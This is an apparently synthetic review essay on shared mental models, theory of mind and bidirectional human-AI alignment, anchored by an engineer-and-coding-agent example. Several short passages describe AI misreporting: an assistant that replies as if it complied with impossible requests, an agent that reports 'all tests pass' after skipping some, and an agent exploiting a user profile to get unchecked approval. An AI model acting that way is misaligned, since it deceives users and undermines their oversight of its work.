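# Shared mental models and mutual theory of mind between people and AI systems

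## What it means for people and AI systems to model each other

A person and an AI system model each other when each represents the other's goals, knowledge and limits, uses that representation to anticipate what the other will do, and revises it as they interact. Qiaosi Wang and Ashok Goel, who study human–computer interaction, call this mutual theory of mind and have built a design framework around it. The idea draws on two older lines of research. Engineers and psychologists watched people operate machines to learn how they understood the equipment, while other psychologists studied how people, and perhaps apes, understand one another.

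Research on shared mental models and mutual theory of mind is now relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. Some researchers think alignment should be mutual, so that people also learn to understand the systems they use.

### Mental models and theory of mind

A mental model is a working picture of how something behaves, which a person uses to explain it and predict what it will do next. A boiler operator uses one when they see the temperature climb, attribute the rise to a stuck valve and expect an alarm within the minute. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed how engineers and cognitive scientists used the term and found surprisingly few explicit definitions. The uses were alike mainly in what a mental model is for, so Rouse and Morris defined it by its functions, which are to let people describe a system's purpose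 and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict its future states.

They still warned that if "mental model" comes to mean everything a person knows about a system, researchers will only discover that people have to know something to do their jobs. They admitted that their own version did not fully avoid this problem.

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly. When Rouse and Morris were writing, a common method was to assume a form for the model, calculate how well someone using it would perform, and adjust the assumptions until the calculation matched what people did. A close match makes the assumed model useful for prediction, but Rouse and Morris pointed out that it does not prove that anyone uses that model. They also cited four studies in which the models inferred from people's behaviour differed systematically from the true model of the system, which suggests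 that people can act on an incorrect model.

The term "mental model" is still imprecise. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers use it interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theories". Some researchers study mental models through interviews, others through prediction tests or drawings. Each method relies on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare.

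Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. The phrase comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because attributing them to others can be used to predict what those others will do.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her short videotapes of a human actor in a cage, trying to reach bananas that hung overhead, lay outside the bars or sat behind a box. After each tape she chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and her three errors all came on one problem, in which heavy cement blocks weighed down the box. Premack and Woodruff thought she saw the actor as wanting the bananas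 and knowing how to get them. But they conceded that this experiment could not settle the matter, because Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events or picking what she would have done herself.

The false-belief test avoids the second difficulty by giving the observer and the observed different information. In the version Leslie (2000) describes, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who goes by the facts will answer "the box", and so will a child who imagines being Sally but forgets that Sally missed the move. To answer "the basket", the child has to combine Sally's wish for the marble with her belief that it is still in the basket, which the child knows is false. Children can do this by about age four, according to studies cited in Leslie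 (1994).

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) distinguishes how people model AI systems from how AI systems model people. People apply theory of mind to AI systems by attributing human-like mental states to them. AI systems build statistical models that predict human behaviour, and these can work without any real grasp of what a belief is. On this view, collaboration does not require the machine to have a theory of mind in the human sense. Mutual modelling requires only that whatever each side represents about the other be accurate enough to act on.

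### An engineer and her coding agent

Suppose an engineer's build, the automated run that assembles and tests her program, is failing on the evening before a software release. She tells a coding agent, an AI system that can read and edit files, run commands and check the results, to get the build passing before the release. An outside library updated itself overnight and broke the build, but she believes her own last change broke it. Like Sally, she is about to look in the wrong place, and an agent that represents only the state of the code will not anticipate that she is going to undo a good change.

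Four models affect how the evening goes. One is her model of the agent: which files it can read, whether it will run every test, and where its error boundary is, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Mistakes in this model can do harm. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's "ignore" list, which tells version-control software what to leave out and often includes files that hold passwords. This user may unknowingly send secrets to an outside company.

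Such mistakes seem to be common, though they are hard to count. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. The assistant could not browse the web, run code or remember earlier sessions, but 450 of the conversations contained at least one request that presupposed an ability it lacked. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some of those users may have been testing whether the request would work. More worryingly, the assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of the cases. In others it replied as if it had complied, which left the user's mistake uncorrected. Coding agents in 2026 do run code, so some of these errors no longer apply, but the cause remains, because tools that look alike still differ in what they can access.

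Experienced users are right about some of what AI agents can and can't do. The developers in *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) valued the breadth of the agents' knowledge, which they saw as greater than any person's. They also knew that agents are poor at learning on the job, which they would expect even a junior colleague to do.

The agent also has a model of her, which researchers call a user model. It includes whatever the system represents about her, whether in a written file or only implicitly in its internal states. Here it might include that she wants to ship tomorrow, prefers small edits and would be furious to find a failing test switched off. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an explicit user model by pairing a coding agent with a second agent that only models the user. The second agent stores complete records of past sessions, an analysis of each session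 and an overall profile of the user's preferences and style. The coding agent can consult it before acting on a vague instruction.

Zhou and colleagues tested the pair on 500 software problems that they had rewritten as vague requests. Language models played the users, following 15 profiles drawn from real developers. Running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, the pair solved 59.7% of the problems, against 18.1% for a standard agent with no user model. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) The benchmark directly tests the skill they had added, since much of what the agent needed was in past sessions or known only to a simulated user who might refuse to answer many questions. In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers doing their ordinary work accepted 86% of the second agent's 174 suggestions, either outright or as nearly right. That trial had no comparison group, so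 it doesn't show whether the work itself went better.

The remaining two are second-order models, in which one party models the other's model. The engineer has some idea of what the agent has on record about her, and this determines what she leaves unsaid. If she thinks it remembers last month's decision never to skip the payment tests, she will not repeat the instruction. O'Brien and colleagues also found users in their logs who wrongly expected the assistant to remember an earlier conversation.

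Finally, the agent may estimate what she believes about it. Suppose it repairs the build but has no access to the server that runs the slowest tests. If it estimates that she expects it to have run every test, it has a reason to say at the top of its report that it could not run those. Without such an estimate, it may write "all tests pass", which is true of the tests it ran but will mislead her. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier systems that model how a person views the machine, one in navigation and one in which a person teaches an AI system.

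The nesting could continue to the engineer's idea of the agent's estimate of her beliefs, and so on. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps of nesting make people uncomfortable. One step is enough to describe most of what can go wrong between the engineer and her agent.

### Alignment in two directions

The best-known proposal to make alignment run both ways is the Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment framework, which Hua Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024 based on a review of over 400 papers. Shen, Knearem and colleagues later argued for it to the machine-learning community in *Position* (2025). The first half of the framework, "Aligning AI to humans", covers which values an AI system should follow, how people specify them and how developers build them in. The second half, "Aligning humans to AI", covers how people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI systems, and how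 individuals and societies change their behaviour in response. For the engineer, this second half would mean learning to tell when the agent's repair is unsound, not learning to obey the agent.

In the half about adapting AI to people, Shen and colleagues treat models of the other party as a way to find out what someone values. People can state their values through principles, ratings or conversation, or a system can infer them indirectly. Shen and colleagues list theory of mind as one way to infer values, along with looking at the options a person discards, their language and their social relationships. They found such indirect inference under-explored in the work they reviewed. They also include systems that anticipate a user's needs from past behaviour or a profile, much as the second agent in *ToM-SWE* does.

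Shen and colleagues are more explicit in the half about people. They want users to update their mental model of an AI system so that their confidence in it matches its capability and track record. They also want users to compare that model with their own way of thinking, to judge whether the system is behaving rationally and ethically. The framework therefore covers both the engineer's model of the agent and the agent's model of her. It has no separate category for second-order models, although Shen and colleagues name "mutual understanding" as a gap in the literature.

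Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, describe a process in which people and AI systems adapt to each other, and in which people both steer the systems and engage critically with them. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories in human–computer interaction, focuses more on mental models. It calls for research on "bidirectional" theory of mind, in which AI systems model users' mental states and users accurately perceive a system's capabilities, boundaries and intentions.

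### The case in four premises

The argument for building AI systems and training people in this way can be put as four premises:

1. Shared mental models, meaning knowledge that team members hold in forms compatible enough for them to anticipate one another, improve human teams.
2. The benefit carries over to teams in which some members are machines.
3. People and AI systems can form accurate models of each other.
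4. AI systems, and the companies that run them, will use their models of a person for that person's good.

If all four hold, mutual modelling should make joint work go better, and better for the person in particular. They could fail separately, however.

Researchers apply the idea of shared mental models to human-AI teams by analogy with human teams. Zhou and colleagues explicitly argue that human developers naturally build mental models of their collaborators, while coding agents have no mechanism for doing so, which leads to wasted effort and misunderstandings. The analogy is weak because a human colleague changes little within a week, whereas a company can replace the model behind a coding agent overnight. Everything the engineer has learned about the agent's error boundary may then be out of date.

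Similar mental models help a team coordinate, but the models can still be wrong. Suppose the engineer mistakenly thinks her last change broke the build, and the agent accepts her theory. They now understand the problem in the same way and can anticipate each other's next move, but they will both look for the fault in the wrong file.

The premise about the person's good is different because it depends on incentives and design as well as on what a system can represent. The second agent in *ToM-SWE* extracts users' intentions, coding preferences and emotional states from their sessions. If the engineer's profile records that she is tired, short of time and inclined to approve a brief summary without opening the changes, an agent could use that entry to put the one risky edit where she will see it. It could also use the entry to write a summary that she will approve without checking, and a more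 accurate profile would make it better at either.

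## What is shared in a shared mental model

In 1990 Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who worked on team training for the US Navy, proposed the idea of a shared mental model to explain how expert military teams coordinated smoothly while saying little. They suggested that team members understood their work in much the same way, so each could anticipate what the others would do or need. They developed the idea further with Converse in 1993. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas add in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* that such expectations matter most when a team has to adapt quickly and cannot stop to discuss strategy.

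A team's ability to coordinate without talking is weak evidence that its members share an understanding of the task. A crew that has drilled one procedure for years may carry it out silently regardless of what its members understand. To test whether shared mental models explain this kind of coordination, researchers had to specify what team members share and find a way to measure it.

### What the models are about

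Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse thought a team would work best if its members shared four models, which Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, summarise. Applied to the engineer and the coding agent who are trying to repair a build before a release, they look like this:

- The equipment model covers the technology the team uses, such as the code repository, the build server and the machines that run the tests.
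- The task model covers procedures, strategies and conditions, including what has to happen before the release and what to do if a test fails.
- The team interaction model covers responsibilities and norms, such as whether the agent may merge a change without her approval.
- The team model covers what members know about each other's knowledge, skills, attitudes and weaknesses. Her picture of the agent's error boundary belongs here, and so does the agent's user model of her.

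Many studies merge the equipment and task models into "taskwork" and the other two into "teamwork". Lim and Klein noted that no one had yet tested whether teams have these four models, and that some teams may need others, such as a model of what their customers want.

All four are fairly lasting. *Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes them from a team's understanding of its situation at a given moment, which can change from minute to minute. The engineer's belief that her last change broke the build is an example of this momentary understanding. She and the agent could agree completely about how releases work and still disagree about what went wrong tonight.

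### Similar, accurate or divided

In research on teams, "shared" can mean that members know the same things, as when two people share an opinion, or that they have divided the knowledge between them, as when two people share a cake. Cooke and colleagues avoided the word because of this ambiguity.

Most studies have looked at similarity, the degree to which members' models match. Similarity is easy to confuse with accuracy, the degree to which a model matches the facts or an expert's model. The engineer and an agent that accepts her mistaken theory have similar but inaccurate models.

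Knowledge can also be divided among team members. A nurse and a surgeon need some knowledge in common, but the nurse does not need to understand everything the surgeon knows. Stout and colleagues give the example of a fighter pilot and the officer who operates the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works, but does need to know when the radar screen is not showing a crucial piece of flight information, so as to supply it.

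The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for a form of divided knowledge in which members of a group know different things and each keeps a rough directory of who knows what. Wegner, Raymond and Erber tested the idea on 59 dating couples in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991). They kept some people with their partners and paired others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences containing facts from categories such as food, history and television, without discussing them. The researchers told some pairs which member should remember which categories. Afterwards each person wrote down what they remembered, and the pair scored a point for every item that either of them recalled.

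Without an assigned division of labour, real couples recalled 31.4 items on average and pairs of strangers 27.6. With one, the strangers recalled 30.1 and the real couples only 23.8. Wegner and colleagues concluded that the couples already had an unspoken division of labour, which the assigned one disrupted. They admitted that the couples' advantage without an assigned division was not very robust. The couples' drop in recall with one is stronger evidence, since a couple with no existing arrangement would have had nothing to disrupt.

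Sometimes it would not help the engineer to know everything the agent knows. If the agent has read all 4,000 files in the project, she would gain very little by reading them too, because the agent can look up any of them in seconds. It would help her far more to know that the agent can compare today's library versions with yesterday's, because then she could ask it to, and they would find the overnight update. The agent does not need to know everything she knows about the customer, only that she is the person to ask whether the release can wait. Even if both of them know the code perfectly, neither will run the slow tests if each expects the other to do it.

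Complete overlap may even harm a team. Cooke and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Richard Klimoski and Susan Mohammed, who regarded it as dysfunctional. A task that needs a team is usually too big for one person, so members who all learn the same things leave part of it uncovered.

Mohammed and Dumville (2001), in *Team mental models in a team knowledge framework*, treat transactive memory as distinct from team mental models but clearly related to them. The two are related because transactive memory is a directory of who knows what, which is also a model and can be wrong. Cooke and colleagues describe a study by Jenkins and Rentsch in which team members predicted how a teammate would rate the importance of various things. The accuracy of these predictions was a better guide to the team's effectiveness than the similarity of the members' own views.

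### How researchers measure it

The usual procedure is to have each team member show how they connect the important concepts, turn each member's answers into a network, and compare the networks. Lim and Klein's study of 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army is an example of this procedure.

They first asked five experts on such teams what makes a team effective, and chose 14 statements about taskwork and 14 about teamwork from the answers. The statements included that members understand the team's task and that members trust each other. For each set, every soldier rated how closely the two statements in each of the 91 possible pairs were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). Other researchers ask people to sort cards or to arrange concepts in a map. Questionnaires are quicker, but they record only how far someone agrees with each statement, not how that person connects the statements.

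Lim and Klein then used a program called Pathfinder to turn each soldier's ratings into a network. Pathfinder places closely related concepts a short distance apart and keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no indirect route is shorter. Suppose A is 1 unit from B, B is 3 from C, and A is 5 from C. The route from A to C through B is 4 units long, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. This removes weak connections and leaves the main structure.

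To compare two networks, they divided the number of links in common by the number of different links in the two together:

similarity = X / (T − X)

The similarity of two networks is X / (T − X), where X is the number of links they share and T is the sum of the number of links in each network. Subtracting X keeps the shared links from being counted twice. If one network has four links and the other has only three of those four, the similarity is 3 / (7 − 3), or 0.75. A team's similarity is the average over all pairs of members. To measure accuracy, Lim and Klein compared each soldier's network with an average of the networks of three army captains.

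The teams' average similarity was only 0.20 for both taskwork and teamwork, although the soldiers had trained together for ten weeks. The captains agreed with each other much more, scoring 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork. In this study, therefore, an "accurate" model of teamwork is one close to the average view of three experts who partly disagreed.

The other common method is to correlate two people's ratings directly. A correlation of +1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means they are exact opposites. Lim and Klein compared the two methods on five of their teams and found that the results had a correlation of about 0.88.

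Similarity and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose the engineer and the agent each rate, from 1 to 5, the six possible pairs of four concepts: the payment module she edited, the error message, the slow tests and the outside library. An expert who knows that the library update caused all the trouble rates the same pairs.

| Pair of concepts | Engineer | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment module and error message | 5 | 5 | 1 |
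| Payment module and slow tests | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Library and error message | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Library and slow tests | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Error message and slow tests | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Library and payment module | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The engineer and the agent gave identical ratings, so their similarity is +1, the highest possible value. Their accuracy is the correlation between their ratings and the expert's. Subtracting the average rating, which is 3 in every column, changes the engineer's ratings to 2, 1, −2, −1, 2 and −2, and the expert's to −2, −1, 2, 1, −2 and 2. The products of the paired ratings add up to −18, and the squares in each column add up to 18, so the correlation is −18/18, or −1, the lowest possible value.

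The example assumes that an agent can fill in such a form the way a soldier would and that its answers reflect what it will act on. Andrews, Lilly and colleagues reviewed research on shared mental models in human-AI teams and concluded that the field still lacked effective ways to measure these models.

Neither score is enough for a team with divided knowledge, since a specialist who knows only their own job will look inaccurate. Cooke and colleagues suggest scoring members on their own part of the work and then checking whether at least one member knows each item. In their invented ten-question test for a pilot and a navigator, the two give the same answer to six questions. That makes their similarity score 60%, but the score doesn't show how many answers are right or who knows them. On average, they get half the questions right. Between them they answer six questions correctly, but the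 navigator gets all six, so the pilot adds nothing. The navigator also scores higher than the pilot on the questions about the pilot's job.

### Does the method matter?

*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 23 studies of about 1,500 teams in total to test whether the choice of method affects the results. It examined team process (what members do together, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up) and team performance (how well the team meets its goals). It included only studies of similarity, so its results do not cover accuracy or transactive memory.

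The table gives their average correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement. Some studies appear in more than one row because researchers who collect ratings of pairs often use them to build a Pathfinder network.

| Method | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings of pairs | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 | 0.39 |
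| Pathfinder network | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Any method that ignores structure | 0.05 | 0.32 |

Teams whose members had more similar mental models performed better, however researchers measured similarity. Similarity was associated with better team processes only when the method captured how members organise their knowledge. This makes some sense, because two people who both rate testing as very important will still get in each other's way if one thinks it comes before code review and the other thinks it comes after.

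The result for process is less certain than it looks in the table. The questionnaire figure averages five studies with sharply different results. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that most of the true correlations in such studies lie between −0.52 and 0.43, so questionnaires may work well in some settings. The Pathfinder figure for process comes from only three studies with 116 teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warned against detailed comparisons between methods until there was more research.

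A more direct test is to use several methods on the same teams. In *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, Resick, Murase and colleagues (2010) had 56 teams of four students run a simulated city and deal with an earthquake. Each student judged the same ten decisions in three ways: by rating how closely each pair was related (the network measure), by ranking the decisions in order of priority, and by rating the importance of each separately. If the three methods measured the same thing, teams that scored high on similarity by one method should have scored high by the others. The correlation between similarity scores was 0.42 for networks and rankings, 0.23 for networks and importance ratings, and 0.02 for rankings and importance ratings. Only the network measure predicted how quickly teams adapted to the earthquake and how well their city did.

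### Construct or metaphor

If three measures of the same ten decisions barely agree, a team mental model may not be a single thing. Klimoski and Mohammed (1994) raised this doubt much earlier in *Team Mental Model*, whose subtitle asks whether it is a construct, which researchers can define and measure, or a metaphor. They thought that enthusiasm for a modern version of the "group mind" had grown faster than the conceptual work. But according to UC San Diego's *Shared Mental Models*, a short reference page, they argued for more research on the idea and proposed a framework linking it to team performance.

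Part of the difficulty is that the standard methods question individuals and then combine their answers. Klimoski and Mohammed held that a team's knowledge also emerges from how its members interact. Cooke and colleagues imagine a cockpit in which the pilot knows of a threat at point A and the co-pilot knows of one at point B. Their combined knowledge covers both threats, but if the co-pilot is too deferential to speak up, the crew may fly to point B as if neither knew of the threat there. If they do talk, they may work out that there is probably also a threat at point C, which neither knew before. Comparing the two pilots' separate knowledge networks would not reveal either outcome.

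*Metaphor no more* (2010), a review of 15 years of research, answered the charge that nobody could measure team mental models by pointing to the many studies that had measured them directly, using a variety of methods. This doesn't show that the methods all measure the same thing, and the results from the simulated city suggest that they often don't. The safest reading is that the similarity of several people's networks for a given set of concepts is a real quantity that can help predict how a team will do, but that a model belonging to the team itself, over and above its members, is still a metaphor.

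## Whether shared mental models improve human teams

The first premise of the case for mutual modelling is that shared mental models improve teams, so aligning members' models should make a team perform better. This is a stronger claim than that the similarity of members' models can help predict how well a team will do, which is also true. Most researchers have measured the models that teams already had and checked which teams did well, while a smaller number have tried to change the models.

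### From a flight simulator to an army assessment

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000), 56 pairs of undergraduates flew a series of missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. The researchers measured how similar partners' mental models were by comparing their networks of concepts. Pairs with more similar models of either the task or the teamwork later worked together better and performed better.

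The researchers also tested how similarity helps. If it works by improving coordination, cooperation and communication (together called team process), it should make no difference between pairs that do these things equally well. Consistent with this, once the researchers accounted for team process, similarity no longer predicted performance, a result called full mediation. With only 56 pairs, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect of similarity that didn't work through team process.

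In a follow-up, *Scaling The Quality Of Teammates' Mental Models*, Mathieu, Heffner and Goodwin (2005) ran 70 student teams on a similar simulator. Teams with similar task models again performed better, but this time team process explained only part of the link. Similar teamwork models predicted no benefit unless they were also of high quality. Mathieu and colleagues judged quality against the models of several experts, because experts can disagree and still all be good at the job.

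Students who spend a few hours at a computer differ greatly from a working team. Lim and Klein studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army, measuring the similarity and accuracy of members' mental models separately. Three weeks later, each team spent a day on a jungle circuit, carrying out six tasks such as laying an ambush and getting injured comrades to a helicopter. Trained assessors rated how efficiently and how well the team did each task. The army had assigned soldiers to teams at random, so like-minded friends could not have picked each other.

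Similarity correlated with performance at 0.29 for taskwork models and 0.21 for teamwork models. Accuracy correlated with performance at 0.42 and 0.23, respectively. The two measures overlap, because soldiers who all agree with the experts must also agree with one another, so Lim and Klein analyzed them together, controlling for differences between the three battalions. Similarity and accuracy of the taskwork models together explained a further 19% of the variation in performance, and each made a separate contribution. For the teamwork models, they explained a further 10%, and the separate contribution of similarity fell just short of statistical significance.

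They had also expected similarity to help more when the models were accurate, as in the 2005 study, but saw no sign of this. The test was weak because similarity was low in nearly all the teams, so hardly any can have agreed strongly on a wrong model.

### What the pooled results show

In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of 3,738 groups. This collection is broader than the one they used to compare measurement methods. It covers "team cognition", which includes both similar or accurate mental models and knowledge divided among team members (transactive memory).

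Team cognition had an average correlation of 0.38 with performance. If both follow bell curves, about 62% of the teams in the top half for cognition would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50% by chance. The average was 0.33 before correcting for unreliable measurement. The correlation varied a good deal between settings, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that the middle 80% of true correlations lie between 0.17 and 0.59.

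The correlation was 0.31 when researchers used an objective measure of performance, such as the number of targets destroyed, and 0.44 when they used someone's judgement, such as a supervisor's rating. A supervisor may credit a team for working smoothly regardless of its results, which would inflate the second figure. But DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus point out that objective results also depend on things a team cannot control, such as the state of the economy, so a judgement may be the fairer measure of what the team itself did. Still, 0.31 is the safer number for judging whether teams achieve more.

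Team cognition, meaning the knowledge that members share or divide among themselves, helps predict performance even after accounting for how members behave towards one another while working and how attached they feel to the team. Behaviour and attachment together explained 11.6% of the variance, a measure of how much teams differ in performance. Adding cognition raised this by more than half, to 18.4%, although over 80% of the variance remains unexplained. The calculation combines averages from several meta-analyses because no one had measured all of these things in one large set of teams, and the link between cognition and attachment came from only seven correlations.

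*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with almost twice as many studies. Most results held, but one reversed.

| | 2010 analysis | 2017 update |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 65 | 128 |
| Team cognition and performance | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Matching knowledge and performance | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Divided knowledge and performance | 0.44 | 0.29 |
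| Variance explained without cognition | 11.6% | 11.7% |
| Variance explained with cognition | 18.4% | 16.7% |

In the update to the 2010 analysis, matching knowledge appeared more useful than divided knowledge, reversing the original result. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had explained that result by arguing that members of a specialist team need to know their own field and whom to ask about everything else. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that the result changed because teams have become more specialised and more spread out, so they depend more on a common understanding of the problem.

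The change is so large that it probably comes from differences in which teams, tasks and questionnaires the older and newer studies happened to include. Both analyses give larger studies more weight, so if the update kept all the older studies, the newer ones must average roughly 0.45 for matching knowledge and 0.19 for divided knowledge. A third batch of studies might reverse the order again.

Questionnaires are especially problematic for measuring divided knowledge. Many researchers use a survey by Kyle Lewis, which asks members what they think about their team's specialisation, credibility and coordination. A team that coordinates well will tend to score highly on this survey whether or not its members know who knows what. In the 2010 analysis, the average correlation with performance was 0.35 in studies that measured only specialisation and 0.47 in studies that used a broader measure.

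Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, asked which teams benefit most. Their overall figure was also 0.35, from 107 studies and 7,778 teams. The 2017 analysis of performance used 107 correlations and 7,775 teams, so the two must have used largely the same data, and the matching result is hardly independent confirmation.

The hypothesis was that shared or divided knowledge matters most when a team has little else to rely on. For example, a team without a clear leader has to work things out for itself instead of waiting for instructions. Some of the results fit this hypothesis. The correlation was 0.35 in teams without a clear line of authority and 0.28 in teams with one. It was 0.42 in teams of mixed gender, age or background and 0.32 in more uniform teams.

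Niler and colleagues also predicted that knowledge would matter more when members work in different places or at different times, since they cannot easily see and correct each other's mistakes. They found the opposite. The correlation was 0.36 in teams that worked mostly at the same time and 0.22 in teams that did not, and it was 0.35 for teams in one place and 0.27 for scattered ones. Only six studies covered teams working at different times and only three covered scattered teams, so these differences may not hold up in further studies. Still, the results fit poorly with the suggestion that spread-out teams depend more on a shared understanding.

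### Do the models cause the success?

Similar mental models may accompany good performance without causing it. Able people, for example, may learn a task well and therefore both agree about it and perform it well. Success can also produce agreement. Van Rensburg, Santos and de Jong (2023), in *Sharing time and goals in dyads*, found that perceived similarity of mental models helped explain why pairs who had worked together longer performed better. But a pair that is doing well may simply conclude that they think alike.

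Measuring the models first, as the flight-simulator and army researchers did, makes it less likely that success produced the agreement, but it does not account for differences in ability. It is also unclear whether similarity simply comes before good teamwork. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, similar models led to good process, which led to good performance. But in *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships*, which used a simulated construction project, good process helped all teams and helped those with similar teamwork models more.

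DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared experiments with other studies and found almost the same link between cognition and performance, 0.35 and 0.36. This similarity is weaker evidence of causation than it seems, because researchers can randomly assign teams to different kinds of training but cannot assign them mental models. Even in an experiment, the link between the models teams end up with and their performance is still a correlation.

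The training experiments at least show that people can deliberately change a team's mental models. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) put 237 undergraduates into 79 three-person teams, each running a simulated tank platoon. They varied how the leader briefed the team, whether the team was trained in how to interact, and whether the battlefield it then faced was familiar or new. Both the training and the briefings affected the members' mental models, and teams with better models communicated and performed better. The models predicted performance more strongly on the new battlefield, which supports the original theory that shared models matter most when a team has to adapt.

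Other experiments used cross-training, which teaches members about their teammates' jobs through descriptions, demonstrations or taking a turn themselves. *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues, 1998) tested 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task and found that rotating members through each other's positions was effective. *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) reported two experiments with 45 and 49 teams. In both, cross-training made members' models of how the team should interact more similar, and better coordination accounted for the link between similar models and performance. That agrees with the result from the student pairs in 2000.

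Cross-training does several things at once, which weakens this evidence. Someone who has spent an hour in the navigator's seat has a mental model more like the navigator's, but can also fill in for the navigator, notice their errors and sympathise when they are slow. Any of these could help the team. A cleaner experiment would teach every team equally good procedures but vary whether teammates all learned the same one. If the teams with a common procedure did better, similarity would be the only obvious reason.

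The experiments so far give fairly good evidence that training people to understand each other's work helps a team, at least for students in short simulations, but weaker evidence that it helps by making their mental models more similar.

### When everyone is wrong together

In principle, the accuracy of a shared mental model should matter a lot. Lim and Klein point out that team members who agree on a wrong model may work together smoothly towards the wrong goal.

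The evidence on whether accuracy predicts team performance is mixed. It did in the Singapore Army and, according to Lim and Klein, in the tank experiment. They also cite a study by Webber and colleagues in which it did not, and in the 2005 flight-simulator study model quality had no effect by itself. In the 2010 meta-analysis, the average correlation with performance was 0.34 for accuracy and 0.30 for similarity, a difference too small to show that either matters more.

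One reason may be that researchers usually study tasks with a known right answer and train everyone in it beforehand. Members who have had the same good training tend to be right when they agree, so similarity is partly a sign of accuracy, and the studies include few teams whose members agree on something wrong. Outside the laboratory, where a team may have no expert to check against, agreement is a less reliable sign that its members are right.

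A related danger is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a close-knit group wanting agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. Having similar mental models differs from groupthink because people who see a problem alike can still challenge each other's conclusions, but they are less likely to notice a mistake they share. Some research has linked variety in members' views of the task to better group decisions.

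DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found no sign of this cost of shared models in decision-making teams, where it should show up most if it were serious. Matching knowledge correlated with performance at 0.40 in decision-making teams, such as management groups, and at only 0.25 in teams that carry out physical tasks together, such as combat and sports teams. They had predicted a stronger correlation in the physical-task teams.

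The figure for decision-making teams comes from only nine correlations, which varied widely, and it mixes similarity with accuracy, so it does not show that groupthink is harmless. The figure for physical tasks is more reliable because it comes from 20 correlations that largely agree. It fits the theory poorly, however, because the idea of shared mental models came from watching expert military crews, the kind of team in which matching knowledge had the weakest link with performance.

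### Knowledge or interaction?

A more radical criticism came from Nancy Cooke, who had earlier worked on how to measure team knowledge but came to think that such measurements miss most of what makes a team effective. In *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), Cooke, Gorman, Myers and Duran argued that team cognition is something a team does in a particular situation, and that researchers should study it by observing the team as a whole rather than by comparing what its members know.

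Much of the evidence from Cooke and her co-authors came from three-person crews who flew a simulated drone. One member flew it, one planned the route and one took photographs. The crews kept improving over many missions, even though their members' individually measured knowledge changed little after the initial training. Cooke and her co-authors thought the crews improved because their members got better at passing information to one another.

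In 2010 Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen tested this idea against cross-training. They cross-trained some crews and trained others by repeatedly disrupting their usual ways of coordinating, so that they had to find new ones. The crews trained with disruptions did better in most of the later test missions. This is a problem for the premise that shared knowledge is what a team needs, because the training designed to produce shared knowledge was less effective.

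The main reply is that knowledge and interaction shape each other. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus cite the psychologists Steve Kozlowski and Daniel Ilgen, who argue that repeated interactions between members create shared expectations, which then guide later interactions. A crew member who sends the photographer the altitude before being asked is interacting well, but also knows what the photographer needs. The explained-variance calculation supports this reply too. If only interaction mattered, adding cognition to a prediction that already included team behaviour should not have improved it, but it raised the explained variance by 6.8 percentage points in 2010 and 5 in the update.

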